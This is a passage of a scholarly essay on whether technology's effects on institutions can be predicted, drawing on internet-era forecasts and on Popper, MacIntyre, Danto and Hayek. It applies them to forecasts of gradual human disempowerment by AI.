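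Forecasts about states differed in a similar way. John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought censoring the internet was technically impossible. Stewart Baker expected foreign governments to look for ways to control it once they understood its power. Baker's argument was better because he considered what governments would want, and China later built a national filtering system. In Elon University's larger collection, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued in 1991 that an American network would become so tied to the country's economy that other countries would struggle to exploit it. American companies did lead in most of the world, but China built very large companies of its own.

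Book and Frontani report that internet predictions focused more on uses than telephone predictions did. Unfortunately, they do not compare the success of Type B and Type C predictions. Such a comparison could help replace the invented numbers in the earlier likelihood-ratio example. If forecasts that explained how a use would change society came true no more often than forecasts that only said society would change, the permissive reading would look much stronger.

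### An early forecast of use, and a confident failure

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published one of the best forecasts of the internet, *The Computer as a Communication Device*, in April 1968. The first message crossed the ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew, a year and a half later. Both men had run the government office that funded this kind of research. They expected people far apart to work together through linked computers and form "communities not of common location, but of common interest". They also imagined a program that would handle a person's messages and pick out the ones that deserved attention.

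"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) was mostly a forecast of how people would use computer networks, and a superb one. Its discussion of institutions was brief and less reliable. Licklider and Taylor reasonably thought the effect on society would depend mainly on whether access was a privilege or a right, but they also predicted, at least half jokingly, that the work of adapting software to new computers would end unemployment forever. They believed people would be happier choosing whom they dealt with by shared interests rather than proximity. They did not discuss what would happen to the neighborhoods and local associations that got less of people's time.

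Clifford Stoll's February 1995 *Newsweek* article, which Book and Frontani quote without naming him, is the best-known failed forecast. Stoll, an astronomer, had become famous for tracking down a hacker, so he understood networks well. Stoll mocked Negroponte for predicting that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He argued that online shopping wouldn't catch on because his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He added that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

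Stoll argued that online shopping would fail because the internet had no safe way to pay and no salespeople, and others could check those reasons. Payment was the easier problem, since Netscape was already adding encryption to its browser. Amazon opened in July 1995, and customer reviews and cheap returns later did much of what a salesperson does. In 2010 Stoll called his article a "howler".

Book and Frontani say flatly that Stoll and other doubting journalists were wrong, which is a little unfair. Stoll also wrote that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and that has held up. He went wrong in treating the internet's faults in early 1995 as permanent, much as Preece had treated the supply of errand boys.

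### Would cheaper coordination shrink companies?

Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin, at MIT's business school, made a more careful forecast in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1987). They asked when a company would make something itself and when it would buy it from another company. A carmaker, for example, can run its own tire plant or shop around among tire companies.

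In their account, each choice has a production cost and a coordination cost. Production usually costs less in a market, because outside suppliers can specialize and serve many customers. Coordination means finding a supplier, comparing offers, writing a contract and guarding against cheating. It usually costs less inside a company, where a manager can give instructions.

Computers reduce coordination costs in both settings. But markets depend more on coordination, so they gain more. Invented numbers make this clear:

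| | Production cost | Coordination cost | Total | Total after coordination costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it in the company | 100 | 10 | 110 | 105 |
| Buy it in a market | 88 | 26 | 114 | 101 |

At first the company should make the part itself, but once computers halve the coordination costs of both making and buying, it should buy the part. Malone, Yates and Benjamin therefore predicted a shift toward "proportionately more use of markets". They expected companies to keep making things that were hard to describe to an outsider or required equipment useful to only one customer, but they thought computers and flexible machinery would make such cases rarer.

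In 1994 Malone, Erik Brynjolfsson, Vijay Gurbaxani and Ajit Kambil tested part of this forecast in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* They compared investment in information technology with the size of firms in American industries from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. Where investment rose, average firm size later fell, and the link was strongest after two or three years. They used measures such as sales as well as number of employees, since computers can replace workers without the business itself shrinking. The delay makes it less likely that shrinking firms caused the investment, but a third factor, such as foreign competition, could have led companies both to buy computers and to sell off divisions. Although Malone was testing a forecast he had helped make, this was decent evidence, and it came only seven years after the forecast.

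Then very large companies grew up around the internet. Amazon alone came to employ about 1.5 million people. David Autor and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that sales had become more concentrated across most of the American economy since 1982. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15 percent in 1982 to about 30 percent in 2012. Brynjolfsson returned to the question in 2023 with Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang, and this time found that heavier use of information technology was associated with larger firms and more concentrated industries.

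So the forecast of smaller firms failed, or at least stopped being true. The argument about coordination may still be right, but it left out the possibility that computers would also lower production costs enough to outweigh the coordination effect. A company that has written good software for running one warehouse can use it in a hundred more at little extra cost, which favors large companies. If the in-house production cost in the example falls from 100 to 94, making the part costs 99 in total and buying it still costs 101, so the company keeps making it.

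Amazon also shows that firm size was an imperfect test of the original claim. Jeff Bezos told shareholders that independent sellers accounted for 3 percent of the value of physical goods sold on Amazon in 1999 and 58 percent in 2018. Much of the selling moved from one company to a market with many sellers, as Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted, although a giant company owns that market.

They also predicted that the owner of an electronic market would at first favor its own products, as American Airlines did by listing its own flights first in the reservation system it supplied to travel agents. Competition or the law would then force the owner to become neutral. American regulators did restrict the airlines' practice in 1984. The prediction looks weaker for Amazon. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued the company, alleging among other things that it favored its own products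 in search results. If the allegation is true, Amazon was still doing so decades after it became the main place where Americans shop online.

A government that used the 1987 forecast to plan for an economy of small firms would have made a mistake, but figures on firm size could have revealed that mistake, just as figures on profits and rents could have revealed Ricardo's.

### Would easier search bring people together?

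Marshall Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson took up the question that Licklider and Taylor had passed over. They circulated *Electronic Communities: Global Village or Cyberbalkans?* in 1996 and published a developed version in *Management Science* in 2005. The paper models mathematically how people choose whom to communicate with. Each person has an area of interest and can keep up with only a limited number of others. Without a network, people can choose only among those nearby. As the network spreads, they can choose among more people, wherever those people live.

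The internet can integrate groups or fragment them, depending on whether people want more or less variety in their contacts than their surroundings provide. Suppose a chemist has time for ten colleagues, and her university offers two in her specialty and eight in other fields. If she would rather talk only to specialists, she can find eight more online and drop the colleagues in other fields, which leaves her more isolated from those fields. If she works at an institute that employs only chemists and would like to know three biologists, she can find them online too, and she becomes less isolated.

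The chemist's limited attention also matters. If she could keep up with any number of people, she could add specialists without dropping anyone. A faster network doesn't remove this limit, because she is short of time.

The model allows both outcomes, but it can still be wrong because its condition can be observed. Researchers can measure how similar people's contacts are offline and online. The model would fail if, for instance, people wanted narrower contacts, got the means to find them, and ended up with more varied ones anyway.

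In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro calculated how much more conservative the audience was at the news sources conservatives used than at those liberals used. The gap was 7.5 percentage points for online news and 10.4 for national newspapers, compared with 18.7 for people's neighborhoods and 39.4 for the people with whom they discussed politics. Americans' surroundings were thus already more politically segregated than the web, whereas the worry about fragmentation usually assumes that the internet lets people escape the variety around them. However, these data cover visits to news sites and date from 2009 or earlier, before most people got much of their news through social media.

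Much larger studies came from a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, around the 2020 US election. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) examined the political news available to 208 million American Facebook users. Ideological segregation was high in what users' friends and the pages they followed had posted, higher in what users saw, and higher still in what they clicked on, liked or shared. Many news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, and fewer had an almost entirely liberal one. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that the median user got 50.4 percent of the content in their feed from politically like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side.

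This looks like the fragmentation that Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson described, with the difference that Facebook's ranking software did some of the choosing. The collaboration also ran experiments, each lasting about three months, to find out whether changing the feed would change people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) led two of them and Nyhan's group a third:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in what people saw | Effect on political polarization |
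|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: newest posts first, in place of the usual ranking | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, more from moderate friends | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues: no reshared posts | 23,402 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues: less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent | None detected |

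The model describes who communicates with whom, and the Facebook data mostly fit it. The experiments count against an assumption that many people add to the model, that seeing less of the other side makes people more hostile to it. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro had already given a reason to doubt this assumption in 2017, when they found that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least.

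The experiments also have limits. They lasted three months, while adults form their politics over years, and the participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison was unusual for part of the time. If social media changed politics by changing how parties and newspapers behave, an experiment on individual users would not detect it.

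The date of the forecast matters most in assessing the reply that technological change is unforeseeable. In 1996, eight years before Facebook, nobody could have described a ranked feed. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson made their forecast that year without describing one, and they still specified what to measure.

### Effects that the forecasters left out

Book and Frontani also listed what the forecasters in their collection had missed. Nobody expected one internet provider to become much more powerful than the rest, as AOL had by 2002. Nobody foresaw the boom in parcel delivery, the collapse of companies' long-distance phone bills or the financial crisis of the US Postal Service.

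The list needs some correction. Book and Frontani say that the early predictions hardly mention advertising and refer to spam only once, but they quote Dyson on content as advertising and several people on spam. People had also predicted trouble for the postal service. Some expected the telephone to take business from the post office, and Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, an unsourced collection of old predictions, attributes to the US General Accounting Office a 1981 forecast that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. That forecast was right about the direction of the change, but far too early and too large.

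The forecasts that Book and Frontani discuss omit two developments that matter more for institutions. Mitch Kapor, Barlow's co-founder, feared that huge corporations would decide what the network carried, but no forecast describes a company that produces almost no content, ranks what everybody else posts, and so influences which political news most people see. Baker expected governments to control the internet at home, but none mentions governments using it to interfere in elections abroad.

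The forecasters disagreed about whether newspapers would lose their readers. Michael Crichton thought they would, because software could assemble a front page for each person, and Stoll thought they wouldn't. Neither mentioned classified advertising, the small notices for jobs, cars and apartments that paid for much of the reporting. Websites could carry these notices more cheaply and make them easier to search, so a newspaper could lose this income even if it kept every reader. American newspapers' income from classified advertising fell from almost $20 billion in 2000 to under $5 billion in 2012.

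Marshall McLuhan foresaw this in *Understanding Media* (1964). He called classified ads and stock-market quotations "the bedrock of the press" and wrote that newspapers would fold if people found another easy source for that kind of information. He gave no date and named no technology that would do it.

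## Are there reasons in principle why such change cannot be predicted?

Ricardo, McLuhan and a few others explained in advance how a technology could change an institution, but most people did not. We can't tell from the historical record whether the rest could have done better. Three philosophers, Karl Popper, Alasdair MacIntyre and Arthur Danto, argued that part of the future can't be predicted, however clever and well informed the forecaster. If they are right, there might be logical as well as historical grounds for claiming that nobody could have specified the effects of industrialization or the internet. But the permissive reading also requires that mechanisms be unpredictable, and the three arguments are mostly not about mechanisms.

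### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's target was historicism. He used the word for the view that the main aim of social science is to predict history, and that social scientists can do this by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath it. In 1957 he wrote a preface for *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared in Spanish as *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972). There he admitted that the book had shown historicism to be a fruitless method without refuting it, and he outlined a refutation in five steps:

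1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

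Popper called step 2 the decisive one. His informal argument for it was that if knowledge really grows, people can't know today what they will first learn tomorrow. He considered this argument sound but not a proof. In a proof published elsewhere, he tried to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose some physicists start trying on Monday to work out which theory they will discover on Friday. If they succeed on Wednesday, they have discovered the theory on Wednesday, not Friday. If they need until Friday, they are too late to predict it. Popper extended the result to whole societies of predictors who forecast one another.

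This seems right about the content of a discovery, but step 2 sounds broader. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to sequence human DNA in about fifteen years, and they declared the work complete in 2003. They could not have written down the sequence in 1990, but they knew what kind of knowledge the project would produce and roughly when.

Step 3 also needs care, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Everyone who will turn sixty in 2080 has already been born. A medical discovery could change how many of them live that long, but no discovery can add to the number of people born in 2020. Step 1 is itself a broad claim about what drives history, and the argument works only if it stays true, so Popper can't have been ruling out every such claim about the future.

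Popper wrote that his argument is perfectly compatible with testing social theories, such as economic ones, by predicting that certain events will happen under certain conditions. It rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge could influence them. According to a philosophy column from the Mises Institute, Popper accepted predictions of the form "if you want A, do B" and rejected those of the form "A will happen".

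Ricardo's stationary state shows why the difference matters. His conditional claim, that profits will vanish if a growing population depends on a fixed supply of land, may well be true. His forecast that growth would end also required production to keep depending on land. Steam engines already existed when he wrote, but people later improved them and used them across the economy, and the forecast failed without refuting the conditional claim.

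One published objection is that Marx never made unconditional predictions and only pointed to tendencies. Mises Wire mentions this objection but sets it aside because it would show that Popper had misread Marx without refuting Popper's argument. The objection still matters here because any forecaster can claim to be describing only tendencies. Later in the book, Popper argued that trends are real but last only as long as the conditions that sustain them. A forecaster who describes a tendency therefore still has to say which conditions sustain it.

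### Concepts that nobody has yet

MacIntyre makes his argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), where he attacks managers and officials who justify their authority by claiming to know the laws of social life. He took his main example from Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future when one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

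The argument is that predicting an invention requires saying what it is. If the invention is mainly a radically new concept, saying what it is means working out the concept, which is the same as inventing it. So nobody can predict it beforehand. MacIntyre applied this argument to science, Greek tragedy and Luther's theology as well as to machines.

The argument applies only to radically new inventions. Jules Verne, who wrote about flying machines before anyone built an airplane, is an apparent counterexample. MacIntyre replied that the flying machine was new but not radically new, because anybody who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together. He added that Verne was only foretelling, whereas the argument concerns predictions with rational grounds.

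That reply saves the argument, but the argument then applies to much less technology. Bell's telephone exchange combined wires, customers and a central office, and Licklider and Taylor's online communities used ideas their readers already had. Neither was a radically new concept by MacIntyre's test, so his argument does not show that people could not have foreseen them.

A forecaster who lacks the concept of an invention can often still describe what it would do. The man in the Stone Age could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that villages would then trade over longer distances. McLuhan similarly gave his warning about classified ads without needing the concept of a website.

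MacIntyre also tried to reach his conclusion through mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the formula has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could pick out some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's result doesn't rule out a program that is right about only some formulas. Mathematicians will prove a finite number of theorems in ten years, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it, though nobody may know which program that is. MacIntyre conceded that this part of his case was controversial among logicians and did not offer any of it as a strict proof.

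He named three other sources of unpredictability:

- **Decisions that people have not yet made.** I may be unable to predict my own choice while a well-informed observer can. But the observer has choices to make too, and those choices may affect mine, so the observer's forecast of me has gaps as well.
- **People's attempts to outguess one another.** Each tries to predict the others while staying hard to predict, and often misleads them on purpose. Several contests usually run at once, with no fixed list of players.
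- **Accident.** MacIntyre's examples include Napoleon's cold at Waterloo and the molehill that killed William III, whose horse stumbled on it.

A board game of the Battle of Gettysburg illustrates the trouble with the list of players. A fairly good player can win it for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will fight, where and for how long, whereas Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. MacIntyre found the same mistake in a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War. The Tet offensive contradicted its predictions, and its designers wondered how to include the factors they had missed. MacIntyre thought nobody could have listed all the relevant factors in advance.

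These are good reasons not to expect names, dates or the order of events. MacIntyre still thought social life was partly predictable. People keep to schedules so that others can rely on them. Statistical patterns, such as the number of colds in winter, hold even when nobody knows their causes. Nature imposes limits through things like malnutrition and disease. Society also has causal regularities, such as the link between class and educational opportunity in nineteenth-century Britain and Germany. He thought the best generalizations about such regularities hold "characteristically and for the most part", and that they survive some counterexamples because nobody can state exactly where they apply.

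This comes close to permitting loose forecasts, but MacIntyre expected such generalizations to rest on a good deal of research. One of his own forecasts shows what he considered legitimate. He argued that a state trying to make society wholly predictable would need a predictable organization to do it. But studies had found that organizations that adapt well let their members improvise, and that close monitoring suppresses intelligence and initiative. So the project would become rigid and inefficient, which might eventually help defeat it. He gave no date, and warned that the victims of Auschwitz and the Gulag could tell us how long the wait might be. The forecast has almost no detail, but it includes a mechanism, and historians could check it against the records of real dictatorships.

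MacIntyre made a harsher version of his case in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), which argues that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social life lacks, so the attempt to explain society scientifically must fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that if this were correct, there could never be any social science. That objection is fair to the 1972 paper but has less force against *After Virtue*, where MacIntyre defends the findings of social scientists and only denies that they are laws.

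The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of the 1972 paper but thought unpredictability was the wrong place to start. In *A Response to MacIntyre*, Taylor (1972) traced unpredictability to the way people's understanding of themselves helps make an event what it is. For example, whether weavers strike in support of spinners may depend on whether they think of themselves as members of a working class or only as weavers, so an observer who knows everyone's wages could still fail to predict the strike. On this view, to predict how people will respond to machines, a forecaster should study how they see themselves, which is difficult but possible.

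### Descriptions that need hindsight

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it all down. In May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of their Catholic king's governors out of a window. The Chronicler could record the fall in every detail but could not write "The Thirty Years War began today", because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements like this, which describe one event by referring to a later one.

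"The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the 1760s" is another such sentence. It helps explain why Wrigley's Londoner knew of no revolution at home. But people can foresee a change's effects without having a name for the change. The cotton spinners of 1780 had never heard of an Industrial Revolution, yet they saw who would control the machines.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent reassessment, separates two reasons why the meaning of an event may become clear only later: a later event that bears on it has not happened yet, or people lack a concept they need to understand it. For example, people may lack the concept of glacial action. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and failed to notice the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. By 1842 Darwin thought the signs of a glacier there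 were as plain as the signs of fire in a burned-down house.

These situations are very different for a forecaster. More research in 1618 could not have revealed how long the war would last, whereas someone could have found the glacier's traces in 1831. *What did Danto show?* concludes that little follows in practice, since nobody would give up an investigation because better concepts may come later. People usually arrive at better concepts by investigating.

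Danto wanted a stronger conclusion, that nobody can have historical knowledge of the future. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, finds two arguments for it and accepts neither as it stands. One assumes that a statement about the future is not yet true, so nobody can know it. Haddock replies that Danto gave no argument for this assumption. The statement that Argentina invades the Falkland Islands at some time after December 10, 1980 might be true no matter when somebody says it.

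Danto's other argument was that if we knew what future historians would know about us, we could act differently and prove them wrong. Haddock repairs it by starting from the idea that a belief isn't knowledge if somebody could easily have made it false. Suppose a man believes that a bell will stay silent until noon. The ringer intends to ring it at eleven but forgets. The man's belief was true only by luck, so it wasn't knowledge.

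The repaired argument applies to anything that somebody could easily change. For example, nobody knows the date of a decree for certain, because one minister can postpone it. The argument is much weaker against a change that no single person could easily stop, such as the fall in the price of cotton yarn. Haddock concludes that Danto showed that historical foreknowledge has limits, but not that it is impossible. Haddock also concludes that it would be better to ask people who claim such knowledge what they base it on, then examine each answer.

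The argument also concerns knowledge, but most forecasters need only estimates. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

Louis Mink, a philosopher sympathetic to Danto, gave an example that *What did Danto show?* quotes. People can predict that famine will bring about migration, but not how many will leave, when they will go or where. Mink thought every event may be predictable under some description and unpredictable under others. A forecast of the newspapers' loss of classified advertising, made in 1964, shows how much depends on the description:

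| What somebody might have said in 1964 | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| "In 1995 a programmer in San Francisco will start a free listings service." | Unmade decisions and accident |
| "Advertisers will move to the World Wide Web." | The missing concept, if the web counts as radically new |
| "This is the last generation of prosperous local newspapers." | Hindsight, for anyone who claims to know it |
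| "If people find another easy source of classified ads, newspapers will fold." | Nothing in the three arguments |

The last is close to what McLuhan actually wrote, and it contains the mechanism.

### The trouble for forecasts of decline

These arguments partly support gradual-decline accounts. Nobody should demand that a forecast name the company that will run a country's tax office in 2045. If AI leads to institutions that need radically new concepts, nobody can describe those institutions now. Danto's point also fits Christiano's remark that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. "Human control began to slip in 2026" is a narrative sentence, and people could be sure of it only much later. For the same reason, forecasters can report that voters or workers have lost some particular influence, but they can't yet know that the loss was the beginning of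 a lasting decline.

Popper's argument is more of a threat. He aimed it at people who claim to know where society is heading, not at those who demand dates and names, and a confident forecast that humans will lose control of their economies, states and culture is such a claim. The growth of knowledge also matters more here than in most of history, because AI research is itself a growth of knowledge and the outcome will depend on what people learn about supervising AI systems, sharing the income from them and keeping governments answerable to citizens. If nobody can predict those discoveries, forecasters can't be confident that they will come too late.

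Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of control to be permanent. This is their most vulnerable claim, because it implies that nobody will ever learn how to reverse the loss. They could answer that people who have lost their influence would be unable to use what they learned. That answer is reasonable, but it describes a mechanism, so a defender who gives it is no longer relying on unforeseeability.

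The direction of a change is sometimes easier to foresee than its particulars, as with Mink's famine, but Popper's argument does not support this as a general rule, and the record is mixed. Engels correctly predicted the year of the 1847 crisis but was wrong about where it would lead. In Popper's terms, the date of a scheduled election may be safer to predict than the form of government a century later, because new knowledge has much longer to affect the outcome.

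A defender who uses Popper's argument to excuse missing detail therefore weakens the forecast itself. The argument is a reason to be less confident that decline will happen, but it does not make decline unlikely, and it counts equally against a confident forecast that people will stay in control. A more cautious defender might give decline a probability of, say, 30 percent. That estimate is consistent with Popper's argument, but the defender would need some other basis for it.

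Forecasters can avoid this problem by making their forecasts conditional. Popper rejected predictions like "Humans will lose control of the state" but accepted predictions like "If governments stop depending on their citizens' labor and taxes, and nothing else gives officials a reason to listen, citizens will lose influence." The conditional forecast leaves room for new knowledge, because somebody may discover another way to give officials a reason to listen. It also states a mechanism, which the permissive reading would allow forecasters to omit.

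Even if all three arguments are right, someone could still write the caricature scenario that Roger asked for. The writer could make up the companies, dates and laws, and would only have to explain why each step leads to the next.

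## What can be predicted when the details cannot?

The economist Friedrich Hayek probably gave the best defense of forecasts without detail. He thought nobody could predict the particulars of an economy or a living species, but people could often predict the kind of outcome a process would produce. He called this pattern prediction and insisted that evidence could still prove such a prediction wrong. A forecaster who expects AI to erode human control but can't give names or dates might claim to be making a pattern prediction.

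### Hayek on ball games, prices and species

Hayek set out the idea in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) and returned to it in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), where he imagines a ball game between players of about equal skill. Somebody who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still quickly work out which one they are playing and what kinds of moves to expect.

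Hayek's main example was prices. Economists can write equations that relate the price and quantity of every good to those of every other, and anyone who had all the numbers could calculate every price. Nobody can have them all, because they depend on what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances. Hayek liked to recall that sixteenth-century Spanish scholars thought only God could know the mathematical price. The equations are still useful because they describe how prices depend on one another.

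An insurer needs only the overall rate of house fires, because a fire in one house rarely affects a house in another town. Averages can't replace the missing facts about a banking system, where whether one bank's failure brings down others depends on which banks lent to which. Hayek borrowed the term "organized complexity" from the mathematician Warren Weaver to describe systems in which the connections matter as much as the parts.

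In his 1964 essay, Hayek called natural selection probably the best example of a theory that describes a general pattern whose details nobody can fill in. Organisms reproduce, their offspring vary in ways they can pass on, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, species come to fit their surroundings. Nobody could have derived the giraffe from this theory, but it does rule some things out. Hayek's examples were horses that suddenly give birth to winged foals, and dogs born without a hind paw because people had cut that paw off their ancestors for several generations. He admitted that theories become harder to refute as scientists move to more complex subjects, but thought scientists had to accept this to study those subjects at all.

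Hayek also made a pattern prediction in his lecture. Governments at the time were trying to reduce unemployment by increasing total spending. Hayek argued that the new money drew workers into jobs that would last only while the money kept coming, perhaps only while it came faster and faster, so unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating. American inflation fell from over 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983, and unemployment rose as he had predicted, reaching 10.8 percent in late 1982. But economists who rejected his theory also expected unemployment to rise if a central bank raised interest rates enough to stop inflation, because high rates discourage spending. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whose explanation was better. A more useful test would have been whether job losses were concentrated in the industries that the new money had expanded.

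### How much can a theory leave out?

Hayek wrote mostly about missing facts, but the theory can also be incomplete. Scott Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* calls these the data problem and the theory problem. In a data problem, people know which factors matter and how they are connected, but not their values. A theory problem arises when the theory leaves out some factors or connections, so people could not make a precise prediction even if they had every fact.

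Scheall measures a prediction by how many possible events it rules out. The scale runs from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for a prediction that rules out every event but one. A complete theory with no data falls in between. Removing a factor from the theory removes part of the pattern it predicts, and after enough removals it predicts nothing of substance.

In their newspaper forecasts of the early 1990s, Crichton and Stoll argued only about readers. A complete theory of a newspaper's income would also include ordinary and classified advertising. Even without figures, it would imply that a paper loses income if its classified advertisers leave and nothing else changes. Crichton and Stoll could not have learned this from any amount of data on readers.

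The data problem corresponds closely to missing detail, and the theory problem to missing mechanism. Hayek's defense covers the first much better than the second, which favors the limited reading. The match is not perfect, because on Scheall's analysis a gap in the theory weakens a prediction but doesn't always make it worthless. The damage also depends on what is missing. Scheall thinks an explanation of an economic event would suffer more from leaving out economic factors than from leaving out the same number of factors from other fields. Similarly, a gradual-decline account that doesn't connect the loss of jobs to the loss of political influence has a worse gap than one that doesn't mention universities.

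Scheall argues that whether Hayek was right that evidence can refute pattern predictions depends on how strictly one understands refutation. If refutation means that one contrary observation forces everybody to give up the theory, only a prediction of degree 1 can be refuted, since complete knowledge would leave nothing else to blame. In every other case, a defender can blame something unknown. After Europeans saw black swans in Australia, somebody could have defended the claim that all swans are white by suggesting that the Australian climate distorts birdwatchers' color vision. But people can defend theories this way in every science, and few philosophers now accept such a strict standard. Any prediction above degree 0 rules out at least one event, and on a looser standard, seeing that event counts against the theory.

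So Hayek's claim holds in the looser sense, but some failed predictions are still easy to explain away. A winged foal would be hard to dismiss, but someone who had forecast falling wages could easily blame an unexpected war or harvest when wages rose. The more complex the system, the more such excuses there are. Forecasters can limit the problem by listing in advance what would stop the predicted effect, so that other people will notice if they add a new exception after a failure.

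Researchers can sometimes turn a pattern into a precise test as well. Mihnea Moldoveanu, introducing a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena*, uses the example of chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start become large ones later. A simple model of an animal population shows how this works:

$$x_{\text{next}} = r\,x\,(1-x)$$

Here $x$ is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and $r$ measures how fast the animals breed. When $r$ is 2.8, the population settles at about 64 percent of the maximum. When $r$ is just above 3, it alternates between high and low years. At 3.9, two populations that start at almost the same size soon diverge, so nobody can predict how many animals there will be in fifty years. But a biologist can still test whether the alternation starts when $r$ passes 3, as the model implies.

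### Does a good explanation have to predict?

Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* notes that pattern predictions fit badly with the usual picture of science, in which researchers explain events by laws of cause and effect. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defended that picture in 1948. They argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, because in both a scientist deduces an event from general laws and a description of the circumstances. An astronomer uses the same laws to explain last year's eclipse and to predict next year's. On this view, an explanation is incomplete if it could not have been used to predict the event.

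Michael Scriven disagreed in "Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory" (*Science*, 1959), arguing that biologists can explain the past well even where they can't predict the future. Which traits help an animal survive depends on its surroundings, and nobody can forecast every flood, drought and new predator. A biologist can see after a flood why the good swimmers survived, but could have said beforehand only that good swimmers would probably do better if a flood came.

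Scriven also used the case of paresis, a form of brain damage that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, though most of them never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis, but no doctor could have predicted it. Hempel answered in 1965 that this explains little, just as buying a ticket is necessary to win a lottery but doesn't explain why a particular person won.

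Neither Scriven's view nor Hempel's offers much help to someone who forecasts without a mechanism. Scriven's view implies that even a very good theory may support only conditional predictions, while on Hempel's view an account that could not have predicted an outcome does not fully explain it.

Hempel made one concession that is more useful to the permissive reading: he came to doubt that every good prediction is also an explanation. Small white spots inside a child's cheeks reliably mean that measles is coming, but they don't cause it. So people can make a sound forecast without knowing the mechanism. However, doctors trust the spots because they have seen measles follow them many times, and nobody has a similar record of past AI-driven declines to learn from.

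### Mechanisms that work in both directions

A mechanism alone may not be enough, because some mechanisms can have opposite effects. In "A Plea for Mechanisms" (1998), the social theorist Jon Elster defined them as common causal patterns "triggered under generally unknown conditions or with indeterminate consequences". His mechanisms have the form "if A, then sometimes B", whereas a law has the form "if A, then always B".

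The same cause can trigger opposite responses. Some children of alcoholics drink heavily because they copy their parents, and others never drink because of what they saw at home. Both explanations are convincing afterward, but nobody can use them to predict which children will drink. In other cases, one cause has two opposing effects at once. A higher income tax gives people a reason to work less, because an extra hour of work pays less, and a reason to work more, because they are poorer. Nobody can say which effect is larger without measuring both.

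The telephone had opposing effects on cities, helping people leave them while also helping companies gather their offices downtown. Hayek's view of laws raises a similar problem for prediction. He thought that any simple relation between two things in a complex system holds only while everything else stays the same.

Elster's point is a serious problem for forecasts of institutional decline. Suppose a government stops needing its citizens' labor. Officials then have less reason to please them, but citizens who notice this may organize and demand more protection. An account that describes only the officials' response gives a mechanism but no good ground for predicting whether citizens will end up with more protection or less. Forecasters can look for what determines the direction, as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did when they predicted that easier search would narrow people's contacts if people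 wanted narrower contacts than their surroundings offered. Otherwise, forecasters have to estimate the size of each effect.

### Knowing where a process ends but not how it gets there

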